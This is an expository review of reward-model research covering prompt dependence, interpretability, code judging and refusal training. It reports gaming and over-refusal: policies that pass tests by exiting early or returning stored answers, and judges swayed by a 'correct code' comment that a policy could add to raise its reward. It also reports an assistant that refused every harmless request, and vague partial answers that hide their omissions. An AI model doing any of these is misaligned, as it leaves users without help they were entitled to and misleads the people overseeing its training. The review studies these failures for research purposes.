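If length, tone and familiar style predict most choices, a reward model could do fairly well without using the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this by scoring each response under its own prompt and under four random prompts from other conversations. For five openly available reward models with about 8 billion parameters each, the response scored highest under its own prompt 88–99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A wrong prompt lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average. When the researchers replaced the response with a generic offer of help, that offer scored highest under the original prompt only about as often as chance, so the advantage came from the match between prompt and response.

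*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether a reward model can tell which style suits a prompt, which is harder than recognising whether a response is on topic. A language model writes a prompt to suit each of four responses that differ in style. For the term "armed robbery", a terse, formal response goes with a prompt for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one goes with a prompt for an explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3, which had scored 99% in the wrong-prompt test, picked the better match in 70% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Its scores therefore reflect a prompt's topic much more reliably than its more specific demands.

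In mathematics, some reward models seem to depend surprisingly little on the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied reward models trained on solutions labeled correct or incorrect, not on human preferences. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model to choose among 16 solutions to each problem, which raised the policy's average accuracy over four test sets from 64.4% to 66.5%. Accuracy was still 66.1% when they deleted the question from the reward model's input, and 65.4% when they replaced it with one from another problem.

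The authors conclude that such models score a solution more on whether it is coherent than on whether it answers the question. But a written solution usually repeats the important numbers, so a reward model can often infer the question from it. The question also mattered more with a weaker policy. Choosing among eight of that policy's solutions raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2% when the reward model saw the question, and to 32.2% when it didn't. Leaving out the question therefore removed more than a quarter of the gain. With the wrong question, accuracy was 24.0%, slightly below the 24.8% without selection.

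The prompt also affects the general level of scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts accounted for 34–64% of the variation in six reward models' scores on one dataset, but almost none of the variation in people's ratings of the same responses.

Yet these differences sometimes reflect the quality of the responses. On another dataset, where people's ratings did vary between prompts, the researchers kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores across all prompts. They then repeated the selection after subtracting the average score of the other responses to the same prompt from each score. For the three reward models trained purely on pairs, this lowered the average human rating of the selected responses by 0.15 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. A network that learns from pairs to recognise good answers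 probably applies what it has learned to every prompt, so prompts with better answers tend to get higher scores even though the loss does not require it.

### Projecting activations onto the reward direction

The experiments so far change the input or the training data and observe the score. Researchers can also examine the vectors of numbers inside the network, called activations. A standard reward model computes its score from the last token's final vector h as

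r = w · h + b,

where w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. Multiplying h by w entry by entry and adding up the results measures how far h points in one particular direction, the reward direction. Changes to h along this direction alter the score, and changes at right angles to it do not.

The network builds h as a running sum. Each layer adds two outputs to the sum, one from an attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from an MLP component, which processes each token's vector separately. The score therefore splits exactly into one contribution per component. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software that computes these contributions and applies it to two 32-layer reward models, using about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench.

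In an older Skywork model, the score difference between the chosen and rejected responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. The last three MLP components made the largest contributions on nearly every pair. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate quality ratings, the difference appeared earlier and at more varied depths.

A second experiment did not support the inference from this result that the late layers decide which response is better. Nadaf ran the model on the chosen response while replacing one component's output with its output for the rejected response, and measured how much the score changed. If a component's contribution reflected its importance, replacing components with larger contributions would change the score more. The rank correlation between contribution and score change averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork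 pair, the last MLP contributed the most to the score, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing the first MLP had the largest effect.

Nadaf attributes this to the other components, which can compensate for a missing late one, whereas everything later depends on the early ones. Replacing the first layer's output is also close to replacing the words of the response, so its large effect doesn't show that a preference is located there. The comparison used only three pairs per model, which is enough to show that a component's contribution can be a poor guide to its causal role, but not how often this happens.

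Nadaf also derived directions for concepts such as verbosity and agreement from contrasting examples, and compared them with the reward direction. In the Skywork model, the directions for confidence and hedging both pointed towards higher reward, with cosines of 0.26 and 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so their directions probably capture something besides the concepts they are named after. The software's tests for specific biases used at most three pairs each, too few to establish what the model rewards.

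### Building a reward model from readable features

SARM, a system that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, takes a different approach and builds the reward model so that people can read its parts. It uses a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues applied to differences between responses, but applies it to the activations of the language model itself. The team first trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer, using 50 million text sequences from the web. They then removed the later layers, fixed the autoencoder's weights, and trained the remaining layers and one weight per feature on ordinary preference pairs. The score is

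r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … ,

where each z is the strength of a feature in the response and each w is its learned weight. The version built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response.

GPT-4o named each feature based on passages that activated it. Features it associated with calculations and programming, or with ethical considerations, have positive weights, while those it associated with offensive language or harmful advice have negative weights. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork model of the time, so the readable structure did not require sacrificing accuracy. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer lowered SARM's score to 68.4.

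The team also tested whether they could change what the model rewards. They picked the feature most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for appropriate responses to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly moved. Because the score is a weighted sum, changing a feature's weight always changes the score when that feature is active. The useful finding is that the feature was active mainly where the team expected.

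The feature names are less certain than the weights. One of the sample passages for the "ethical considerations" feature is a polite closing with no ethical content: "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A reward model that gives the feature a positive weight may therefore be rewarding a shallow cue rather than ethical content. The published examples also don't show how much of the score depends on length, tone or formatting compared with correctness.

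SARM can explain only its own scores, and a conventional reward model trained on the same pairs may rely on different features. Nadaf's software can apply a sparse autoencoder to an existing reward model and measure how closely each feature aligns with the reward direction, but the paper leaves that experiment for future work.

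## Code: running correctly versus looking correct

When a person chooses one program over another, their choice may reflect any of four properties. The chosen program may compile, meaning a computer can turn it into something that runs. It may pass a set of tests, do what the user wanted, or read well, with clear names and helpful comments. But a program that compiles can return wrong answers, one that passes every test can still do something the user didn't ask for, and a correct program can be hard to read.

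A reader can tell from a program's text whether it is clearly written, and can often spot an error that would stop it compiling. Predicting whether it passes a test requires working through it step by step, which soon becomes impractical in a long program. Whether it does what the user wanted also depends on the request, and the user may need to try a game or a web page to find out. A standard reward model receives only the text of the prompt and the response, so it has to predict what a program will do without running it.

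### Two median functions

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value once the list is in order, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. Response A is:

```python
def median(numbers: list[float]) -> float:
    """Return the median of a list of numbers."""
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
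    return ordered[middle]
```

Response B is:

```python
def median(x):
    s = sorted(x)
    n = len(s)
    return (s[(n - 1) // 2] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

Both responses compile, but Response A looks more professional because it has a docstring (a description in plain words), type hints (notes on what kind of data goes in and comes out) and descriptive names. Response B has none of these, and its last line takes some effort to follow. But A is wrong for most lists of even length. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns 3, while B returns the correct 2.5. The only sign of the error in the code is that B averages two values and A never does, which readers will notice only if they remember the rule for even lengths.

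A test on the list 1, 2, 3, 4 shows that A is wrong, but other tests might not. Both functions give the right answer for 3, 1, 2, and for 1, 2, 2, 3, where the two middle values are equal. A test also checks correctness only as the person who wrote it understood the request. A user who wanted a value that occurs in the list, such as a typical number of children, might accept 3 and have no use for 2.5.

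The labels for this pair depend on how many annotators run the test. Suppose that 70% of those who only read the code choose A, and that everyone who runs the test chooses B. If nobody runs it, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A scores 0.85 higher than B. If half of them run it, A gets 35% of the votes, and the loss is lowest when B scores 0.62 higher than A. The labels start to favour B once about 29% of annotators run the test.

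Even then, the reward model has to infer from the text what those annotators learned by running the code. If it can't follow the arithmetic in the last line, it can use only cues such as docstrings. Training a policy on judgments by people who can't easily check code might also make the policy's mistakes harder to spot. A later section examines this possibility through a disputed study.

### What people choose after running the code

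*BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website of the same name, built on Chatbot Arena, that runs code before people vote on it. Two anonymous models answer a request, and the site runs both programs and shows the results at the same time, so that a faster model gains no advantage. Users can click through the resulting web page or game and edit the code before they vote for one response, a tie or "both bad". In five months the site collected over 14,000 conversations with ten models. The team analysed 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two turns and in which the code ran.

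Many of these votes concern things people can see. Web design accounts for 36% of the requests and games for 16%, compared with 23% for problem solving. One user checked whether an event-planning page accepted a date and a name, then complained that it looked boring and asked for emojis and brighter colours. Of the recorded testing sessions, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less. A user will find a dead button in half a minute of clicking, but could easily miss a mistake like the one in response A.

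Zhuo and colleagues rank models by user preference rather than listing the features users preferred. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini came first, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.3 at the bottom. The ranking correlated at 0.68 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's coding questions, but at only 0.43 with the ranking from BigCodeBench, which runs tests on Python programs. These figures are rough because the comparisons involve at most ten models and BigCodeBench covers one language. They still suggest that a model can be good at passing tests without being equally good at satisfying users who try its programs.

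The team then gave 15 language models the same pairs and prompted each to choose A, B or a tie. Without the results of running the code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate, matching 59.7% of the votes. With results such as error messages and screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL-72B was the most accurate at 66.2%, up from 58.7%. Thirteen of the 15 models improved, but the other two, both from the InternVL3 family, got worse, one falling from 57.3% to 46.8%. Accuracy rose most on diagrams, probably because the code for a diagram gives little idea of how it will look. Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 56.4% to 76.5% on diagrams.

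Noise in the votes explains only part of the remaining error. Two experienced programmers ran the code for 470 of the pairs and agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time. The models also had less information than the users, because they saw only a screenshot of the opening state and could not click on anything. None of the 15 models was a standard reward model that outputs a number, so the experiment shows how much information running the code adds, but not how well such reward models predict the votes. It also doesn't show how often running the code changed a user's mind, because every voter could see the results.

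### Correctness, speed, readability and security

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested reward models on five qualities of code separately. Its benchmark has about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight programming languages. In each pair, one program is better in functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, or security.

They also trained their own reward models on more than 350,000 pairs of programs, after a first stage on about 110,000 more general pairs. Many of the code pairs come from GitHub, where programmers store and share their work. When a developer changed a file for one clear purpose, such as closing a security hole, the team labeled the new version as chosen and the old one as rejected. Language models checked the purpose of each change and wrote a request that the code could answer. Other pairs come from programming contests, or from existing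 responses into which the team inserted bugs. Most of these labels therefore reflect what a developer changed or what happened when a program ran, not which of two answers a person liked. In most training examples, an instruction specifies the quality to judge.

The table gives each reward model's accuracy on the benchmark's pairs, in percent.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
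|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM, 32 billion parameters (for code) | 73.7 | 57.9 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.6 |
| CodeScaler, 8 billion (for code) | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion (general) | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| Athene-RM, 70 billion (general) | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Themis-RM, 8 billion | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Themis-RM, 32 billion | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |

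The four existing models judge correctness much better than the other qualities, and all except AceCodeRM do worst on speed. Paul and colleagues call current reward models largely unusable for qualities such as efficiency and security. That description fits AceCodeRM but understates the accuracy of Athene-RM, which is right about three quarters of the time on memory use, readability and security. The Themis models have a large lead, but part of it may come from training on the same kinds of pairs. The GitHub changes in the benchmark came through the same pipeline as those in the training data, though from other projects and later dates.

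Correctness and readability are fairly separate skills. A Themis model trained only on correctness pairs got 90.3% on correctness but 62.3% on readability. The benchmark doesn't show how a model would weigh one against the other, because each pair is labeled for only one quality. The two median functions require that choice, since one is more readable and the other is correct. A model could do well on all five columns and still give response A the higher score.

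### How subtle the mistakes are

How accurately a reward model judges correctness depends heavily on how easy the mistakes are to spot. RewardBench 2 has no separate domain for code. Earlier benchmarks rely on small, dated sets such as HumanEvalPack, in which people inserted bugs into short programs. Paul and colleagues found that scores on HumanEvalPack were too close to the maximum to be informative.

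*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by taking both programs from strong language models, whose mistakes tend to be subtle. The problems come from programming contests, and a program counts as correct if it passes all the tests. Judges see the two programs but can't run them. The 7-billion-parameter AceCodeRM, which scored 82.5% on correctness in the Themis benchmark, averaged 52.9% over CodeJudgeBench's three tasks, barely above chance. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 82.1%.

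Judges that reason at length before answering did best. Qwen3-8B, one of these, averaged 65.6%, while a 70-billion-parameter model trained specifically for judging averaged 56.4%. Reasoning lets a judge trace a program on particular inputs, which is a slow substitute for running it.

This seems to conflict with the Themis results, where reward models that output a number beat those that write out their judgment. The likely explanation is that the Themis benchmark had the latter grade each program on its own. When Jiang and colleagues tried this with marks from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs ended in a tie. Judges that compare two programs side by side avoid this problem, as do scalar reward models, whose scores are rarely equal.

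Picking a correct program from many candidates is a different task from comparing two. Paul and colleagues had reward models rank 40 solutions to each of a set of contest problems. The Skywork model placed a fully correct solution in its top ten 90–91% of the time, depending on the programming language. Athene-RM, which had almost the same accuracy on correctness pairs, did so only 25–29% of the time. A developer choosing a reward model for best-of-n could not have told the two apart by their pairwise accuracy.

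### Comments, names and claims of correctness

A comment is a note in a program that the computer ignores, so it can't affect whether the program works. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether comments affect language models that judge code. They collected correct and incorrect solutions that people had submitted to programming contests, removed the original comments, and asked the models whether each solution was correct. They then put the words "correct code" at the top and asked again. The table shows the percentage of Python programs that each judge called correct.

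| Judge | Correct programs | Correct programs with the comment | Wrong programs | Wrong programs with the comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 92.2 | 36.9 | 49.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 88.1 | 36.5 | 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2 | 82.8 | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0 | 83.3 | 16.5 | 41.9 |

The two-word comment made every judge more lenient towards both correct and wrong programs. If all programs carried it, the judges' overall accuracy would stay about the same, though Llama's would improve because it was too strict without the comment. The comment does harm when only some programs carry it. Llama accepted 41.9% of wrong programs with the comment, nearly as high a rate as the 49.0% for correct programs without it. A policy trained against such a judge could raise its reward by adding the comment to everything it writes.

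Other edits had effects in both directions:

- Comments that described the wrong task cut GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Python programs from 84.7% to 60.5%.
- A comment in which the author admitted to being a beginner lowered Claude's acceptance of correct programs from 64.2% to 53.2%, while a claim to be an expert had little consistent effect.
- Replacing variable names with 24 random letters made the code harder for people to read, yet Gemini accepted 48.2% of wrong programs after this change, up from 36.5%.
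- Adding eight functions that the program never used raised Gemini's acceptance of wrong programs to 53.4%. This also made the programs several times longer, so length may explain the effect.

Moon and colleagues also prompted Gemini to write test cases before giving a verdict. This reduced the effect of the "correct code" comment on wrong programs from 11.7 to 6.7 percentage points, but lowered Gemini's accuracy on unedited programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

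Text outside the program can have similar effects. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) left both answers unchanged but added a short note about each to the judge's prompt. When the notes described one answer as having rich formatting and engaging trivia and the other as plain, a GPT-based judge's accuracy at picking the correct test case fell from 77.5% to 62.5%.

Judges should not ignore comments, because a comment that explains how a program works can help a judge check it. When Jiang and colleagues removed comments, the average accuracy of 12 judges fell slightly, from 70.3% to 69.3%. Accuracy was highest, at 71.4%, when judges saw the complete response with its explanations. The order of the two programs, which contains no information, changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14 points.

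All these judges write out a verdict, and most date from 2024 or 2025. For reward models that output a number, the evidence comes from a test set in *Aletheia* (2026). It takes pairs of correct and incorrect programs, then gives the incorrect program features that judges are known to favor and the correct program features they are known to penalize. When Paul and colleagues ran this test, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model preferred the correct program in only 57–58% of pairs, and Athene-RM in 52–54%. The largest Themis model did so in 81–83%, so scalar reward models are not inevitably susceptible to these cues. The published comparison has no scores for the unedited pairs, so it can't show how much of the error the cues caused.

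### Rewarding code by running tests

Developers can avoid many of these problems by running tests on the code instead of using a learned score. Paul and colleagues describe this as the dominant source of reward for training models to write code. The policy writes a program, which is run on inputs with known answers and earns, for example, a reward of 1 if every answer is right and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as it would with a reward model. Docstrings and claims of correctness don't affect the result. If the tests include the list 1, 2, 3, 4, response B earns 1 and response A earns 0.

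Testing code by running it works only for programs that run on their own, whereas most real code depends on other files and libraries. Someone also has to supply the tests. Developers often have language models generate them and keep the ones on which several generated solutions agree, but this can preserve a mistake that the solutions share. Input-output tests don't measure readability, and they can miss security flaws. Measurements of running time are noisy unless the developer controls the machine closely.

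Learned scores remain useful for code that developers can't easily run, for qualities that tests don't cover, and for choosing among programs that pass. But adding a learned score to the test result can rank a failing program above a passing one. Suppose response A fails the tests and gets 0, response B passes and gets 1, and a reward model scores A 1.2 higher than B because A is easier to read. A's total is then 0.2 higher than B's. Developers can avoid this by using the learned score only to rank programs that have passed every test.

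Tests are also a proxy, and a policy can exploit them. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a training setup with two loopholes. A program can exit and report success before the test compares any answers, or it can recognise the test inputs and return stored answers. For example, a median function could return 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 without calculating anything. Either program would earn the full reward without solving the problem.

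Tests can miss bugs even without such a trick if they cover too few cases. If every list in the tests had an odd length, both median functions would pass and earn the same reward. If a developer then used a learned score to choose between them, response A could score higher because of its docstring and type hints.

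## Refusals: when and how to decline

A reward model for a chat assistant has to learn when the assistant should decline a request and how it should word the refusal. Whether to decline depends on the prompt. The assistant should refuse to write working malware but answer "How can I kill a Python process?", an ordinary programming question that only sounds violent. Refusals of the same request can be curt or polite, and they can include an explanation, a lecture or an offer of something safe instead.

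Whether "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is a good response depends on the prompt, so a reward model has to judge the two together. An easier way to lower the loss is to give every refusal the same bonus or penalty. Suppose refusals win 80% of their pairs after harmful requests and 5% after harmless ones, and 10% of refusals follow harmful requests. Refusals then win 12.5% of their pairs overall. A model that ignores the prompt would minimise its loss by scoring refusals 1.95 lower than other responses, even after harmful requests. If refusals instead won 75% of their pairs overall, the same model would score them 1.10 higher, even after harmless requests.

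### Opposite labels in LMArena and HH-RLHF

Refusing the user's request had the largest effect of any feature that Movva and colleagues found in LMArena. With length held constant, refusing is associated with a win rate 31 percentage points lower, and the two responses differ on this feature in 16% of pairs. The preference is reversed in HH-RLHF, where responses that engage with violent or illegal requests have a win rate 14 points lower than those that don't.

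When the team read the LMArena pairs in which the feature was strongest, they found refusals that correctly turned down toxic requests, often losing to an unsafe response. Weaker cases may include needless refusals, which are reasonable to vote against, so the 31 points probably reflect both kinds. Part of the gap between the datasets must also come from who votes, since on LMArena the person judging a refusal is the person who wanted the answer.

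To measure the effect on a reward model, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on LMArena's votes and tested it on the safety part of RewardBench 2. The model picked the right response 8.9% of the time, while random guessing would score 25%. A score that far below chance means it had learned a consistent rule that was wrong for these prompts. The team then took the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped their labels, so that the refusal became the chosen response. After 1,000 swaps, the retrained model scored 46.2%. Its accuracy in the other domains, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the 95% confidence interval of the original model's.

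This is a large gain for a small change, but 46.2% is still less than half the best reward models' score on the same test. The swaps also teach the model only to prefer refusals on requests like these. The other domains mostly test whether an answer is correct or relevant, so they probably wouldn't show whether the model had started to overrate refusals of harmless requests.

LMArena's public leaderboard ranks assistants using the same votes. When Movva and colleagues recomputed the ratings with the swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

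### Compliance generalises, while refusals have to be memorised

Even when people choose refusals, a reward model may not learn a rule from them. In their study of memorisation, Verhoeven and colleagues labelled each response as full compliance, partial compliance or refusal. The models predicted the choice well when the chosen response complied and the rejected one did not, whether or not they had trained on the pair. They did substantially worse when the chosen response was the refusal. In PRISM, pairs with other signs of holding back, such as disclaimers, also had high memorisation scores.

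A reward model that generally favours compliance and has only memorised the exceptions would tend to reward responses that comply with new harmful requests.

The evidence comes almost entirely from PRISM, because responses in Community Alignment rarely differ in whether they comply with the request. In many of PRISM's refusals, the model only declines to give an opinion on a subject such as abortion. A reward model trained on a dataset with many dangerous requests could learn a more general rule about refusing them.

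### Safety features inside a reward model

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked at reward models trained on data of that kind. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the reward model's activations three quarters of the way through the network, which gave 16,384 features. For each feature, they added up its activations over all chosen responses (h⁺) and over all rejected ones (h⁻) and computed

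s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features and keeps rare features from getting extreme values. A positive s means the feature is more active in chosen responses. GPT-4o read examples of the features with the largest positive or negative values and rated their relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The team kept the 32 features that got a 5.

The top feature, number 1472, has an s of 0.59. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. That description fits poorly with the positive sign, which means the feature is more active in the responses people chose. This is probably because good refusals often mention the harm they decline to help with, so the feature may track a subject such as discrimination rather than whether the response supports it.

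To test whether the features matter for training, Shi and colleagues used them to score every pair by how much safer the chosen response appeared than the rejected one. They removed the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs and trained new reward models. Accuracy on the safety part of the original RewardBench rose from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one. Removing a random 4% instead gave 93.0% and 94.3%. Reversing the labels of a small share of the pairs with the strongest safety signal lowered safety accuracy considerably but had little effect on ordinary chat.

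The gains from removing pairs are small and did not grow when the team removed more. The reversal shows that a reward model's judgment of safety can depend on relatively few pairs, as it did in LMArena, and that the damage would not show up in ordinary chat scores.

### What users think of five ways to respond

User studies have generally found that people prefer refusals that offer explanations and alternatives over bare denials, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five response styles, using 3,840 evaluations from 480 participants in the United States. Each participant received a neutral question with a harmless or harmful motive for asking it. For example, someone might ask how vaccines work for a medical school assignment or for a speech that would falsely call vaccines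 dangerous. The participant then read a response that GPT-4o had written in one of the five styles and rated it on seven-point scales.

A direct refusal declines without elaboration, and an explained refusal adds the reason. Redirection declines openly and offers related information. Partial compliance gives general information but omits the usable details without saying so. The table shows the average ratings implied by the study's regression.

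| Response | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Participants liked full compliance best whatever their motive. Those with a harmful motive were about 1.25 points more satisfied with full compliance than with partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues' coefficients, added up for each combination of motive and response, don't support their conclusion that refusals bother people with harmful motives more than people with harmless ones. Satisfaction with partial compliance was the same for both motives, and people with harmless motives were about 0.7 points less satisfied with a direct refusal than people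 with harmful ones.

The team then had six reward models score the same five kinds of response. Five output a number, and the sixth, GPT-4o, was prompted to give a score from −3 to 3. On the neutral questions, most models ranked full and partial compliance highest when the motive was harmless. When the prompt included a harmful motive, they ranked direct and explained refusals highest. The models disagreed more on 440 questions that looked harmful. QRM-Gemma and a Tulu model put full compliance first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower. Partial compliance often came last among the four ways of declining, and several models put direct refusal first when the motive was harmful.

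Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue partial compliance, and that this helps explain why assistants rarely use it. The models' rankings conflict with what users liked, but that doesn't make the rankings wrong. If users' approval were the standard, full compliance would rank highest even when the user's motive was harmful, and a reward model would learn never to favor refusal. The study can't show how far this approval would extend, because participants were playing a role and the researchers had screened every response for harmful content. Full compliance with the vaccine question, for example, was an accurate account of how vaccines work.

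Approval is an even weaker guide to honesty. GPT-4o was instructed to write partially compliant answers that were "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and never mentioned their own limits. Participants still rated these answers slightly more transparent than refusals that gave reasons. They could not see what was missing, so they could not mark the answers down for it. A person with a harmless reason for asking might take the vague answer to be all there is to know and stop looking, whereas after a refusal they would at least know to look elsewhere.

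None of the study's five styles gives the same general information as partial compliance while openly saying that it leaves out the details. Without that comparison, the study can't show whether people liked partial compliance for its information or because it didn't explicitly refuse. If they liked it for the information, a version that admitted the omission might do about as well.

Researchers disagree about whether a response that appears helpful but withholds the core information counts as a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts it as one in its grading rubric. Verhoeven and colleagues grouped partial with full compliance when they reported what generalises. Refusal rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and a reward model trained on one definition may be tested on another.

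### Separate scores and rules for tone

An early way to handle the conflict between helpfulness and safety was to learn a separate score for each. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, cite Safe RLHF, a method from 2023 that treats safety as a cost with a limit. The policy is trained to maximise

helpfulness − λ × cost,

where λ rises when the policy's average cost exceeds the limit and falls when it is below. Annotators no longer have to weigh the two qualities against each other in a single vote. But both scores still come from labels, which may not convey what the developer wanted.

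A reward model can learn to favor refusals even when a request is harmless. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had experienced annotators rate responses to safety-related prompts under detailed guidelines, then trained a reward model on these ratings and a much larger set about helpfulness. The assistant trained with this reward model refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The annotators had rated refusals highly where refusing was right, but only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal for them to rate poorly, so the data contained three times as many good examples of refusals as bad ones. Although the safety data made up only 1% of the training set, the reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. Adding bad refusals to the harmless prompts largely fixed the problem.

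Annotators also missed problems when labelling tone. In one experiment, some favoured responses about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

The team's alternative was to write the rules down and have a language model check them during reinforcement learning. Each rule uses simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "expresses an inability to comply" or "contains judgmental language". The grader estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

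R = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … ,

where r is the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness. To find the weights w, the team generated responses whose correct order they knew, such as a polite refusal, a judgmental refusal and a response with the forbidden content. For each pair, they minimised

loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)),

which is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. There are only about 20 weights for each type of response, so fitting takes minutes on a laptop, and a developer who wants a different tone can edit a rule instead of collecting new labels.

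Team members then judged the trained assistants' responses to 70 requests that called for a refusal and 283 that did not, without knowing which assistant wrote each response.

| Safety signal in training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels, corrected | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

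F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it counts an unsafe response and a needless refusal as equally bad. A developer who cared much more about unsafe responses could reasonably prefer the assistant trained on human labels. Among smaller assistants, the one trained on human labels also did better on style. When a request called for refusal, 94% of its responses had the ideal form, compared with 77% for the assistant trained with the rules and none for the one trained for helpfulness alone.

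Tone is still a problem in newer assistants. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons given in refusals and found that most models cite ethical grounds, which blames the user for asking.

### Safe completions

The methods above mostly sort requests into those an assistant should answer and those it should refuse. Yuan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, show that this decision can depend on how a request is worded. They asked the company's o3 model twice for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic composition. It answered in full when the prompt read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious. Many questions in biology and computer security raise the same problem, because a general answer is harmless but a detailed one may not be.

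Their method, safe completion, judges the response instead of the request. One model scores its safety s from 0 to 1 under a written policy, and another scores its helpfulness h from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

A response can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting safe alternatives. Suppose a user asks for dangerous instructions. A complete answer with helpfulness h = 1 and safety s = 0 gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and an open refusal with useful general guidance might have h = 0.5 and get 0.5. The reward therefore favors helpful refusals over bare ones, which a reward for refusing alone would not do.

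Even when the scores are multiplied, a less safe response can get a higher reward if it is more helpful. A response that includes a few risky details, with h = 0.8 and s = 0.5, scores 0.4, four times as much as the bare refusal. The result depends on how steeply the safety score falls for borderline content.

OpenAI used the method in GPT-5, released in August 2025. To separate its effect from GPT-5's other improvements, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with safe completions and one with refusals. External reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models' responses to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the other model, and found its response more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30%. Automatic grading on a broader set of prompts gave similar results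 overall, although the safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing.

The automatic helpfulness grades are less informative than the reviewers' choices. The grading rubric gives a bare refusal the lowest mark, so a model trained to add advice was almost certain to score higher. When safe-completion models gave unsafe responses, those responses tended to be less harmful. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

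Safe completion can be more honest than the partial compliance in Zheng and colleagues' study, but the reward formula does not guarantee honesty. The definition of indirect helpfulness gives credit for transparent refusals, and in the published example GPT-5 begins by stating which details it won't provide. But a general answer could earn the same reward without saying that it omits details, if the helpfulness model scored it equally. The evaluation rubric gives 3 out of 4 to a response that "partially addresses the request", whether or not it says that something is missing.

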